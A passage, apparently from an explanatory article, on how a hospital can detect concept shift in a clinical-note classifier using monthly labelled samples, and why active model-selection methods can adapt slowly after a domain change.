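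A pure concept shift, such as a new definition of an injury, would not change any of the three numbers. To detect it, the hospital has to label a random sample of new notes every month. With 60 old labels and 60 new ones, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% is only 1.4 standard errors, so the hospital would often miss it. With 200 new labels, the same fall is 1.8 standard errors, and most of the remaining noise comes from the original 60.

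When there is good evidence that the domain has changed, the old labels probably describe the previous domain. Active methods can be slow to adjust because their accumulated probabilities favour the model that did best before the change. Online LLM Picker, for example, sums losses over the whole stream, and Turrin and colleagues tested it only on random draws from fixed test sets, without drift. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), an active method that chooses among four fixed candidates restarts at every domain boundary. The boundaries were known in that experiment, but the hospital has to infer them.

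It should therefore keep the whole pool, including the 11 candidates it rejected in January. Storing them costs almost nothing, and one of them may be the best classifier for the new ward's notes.
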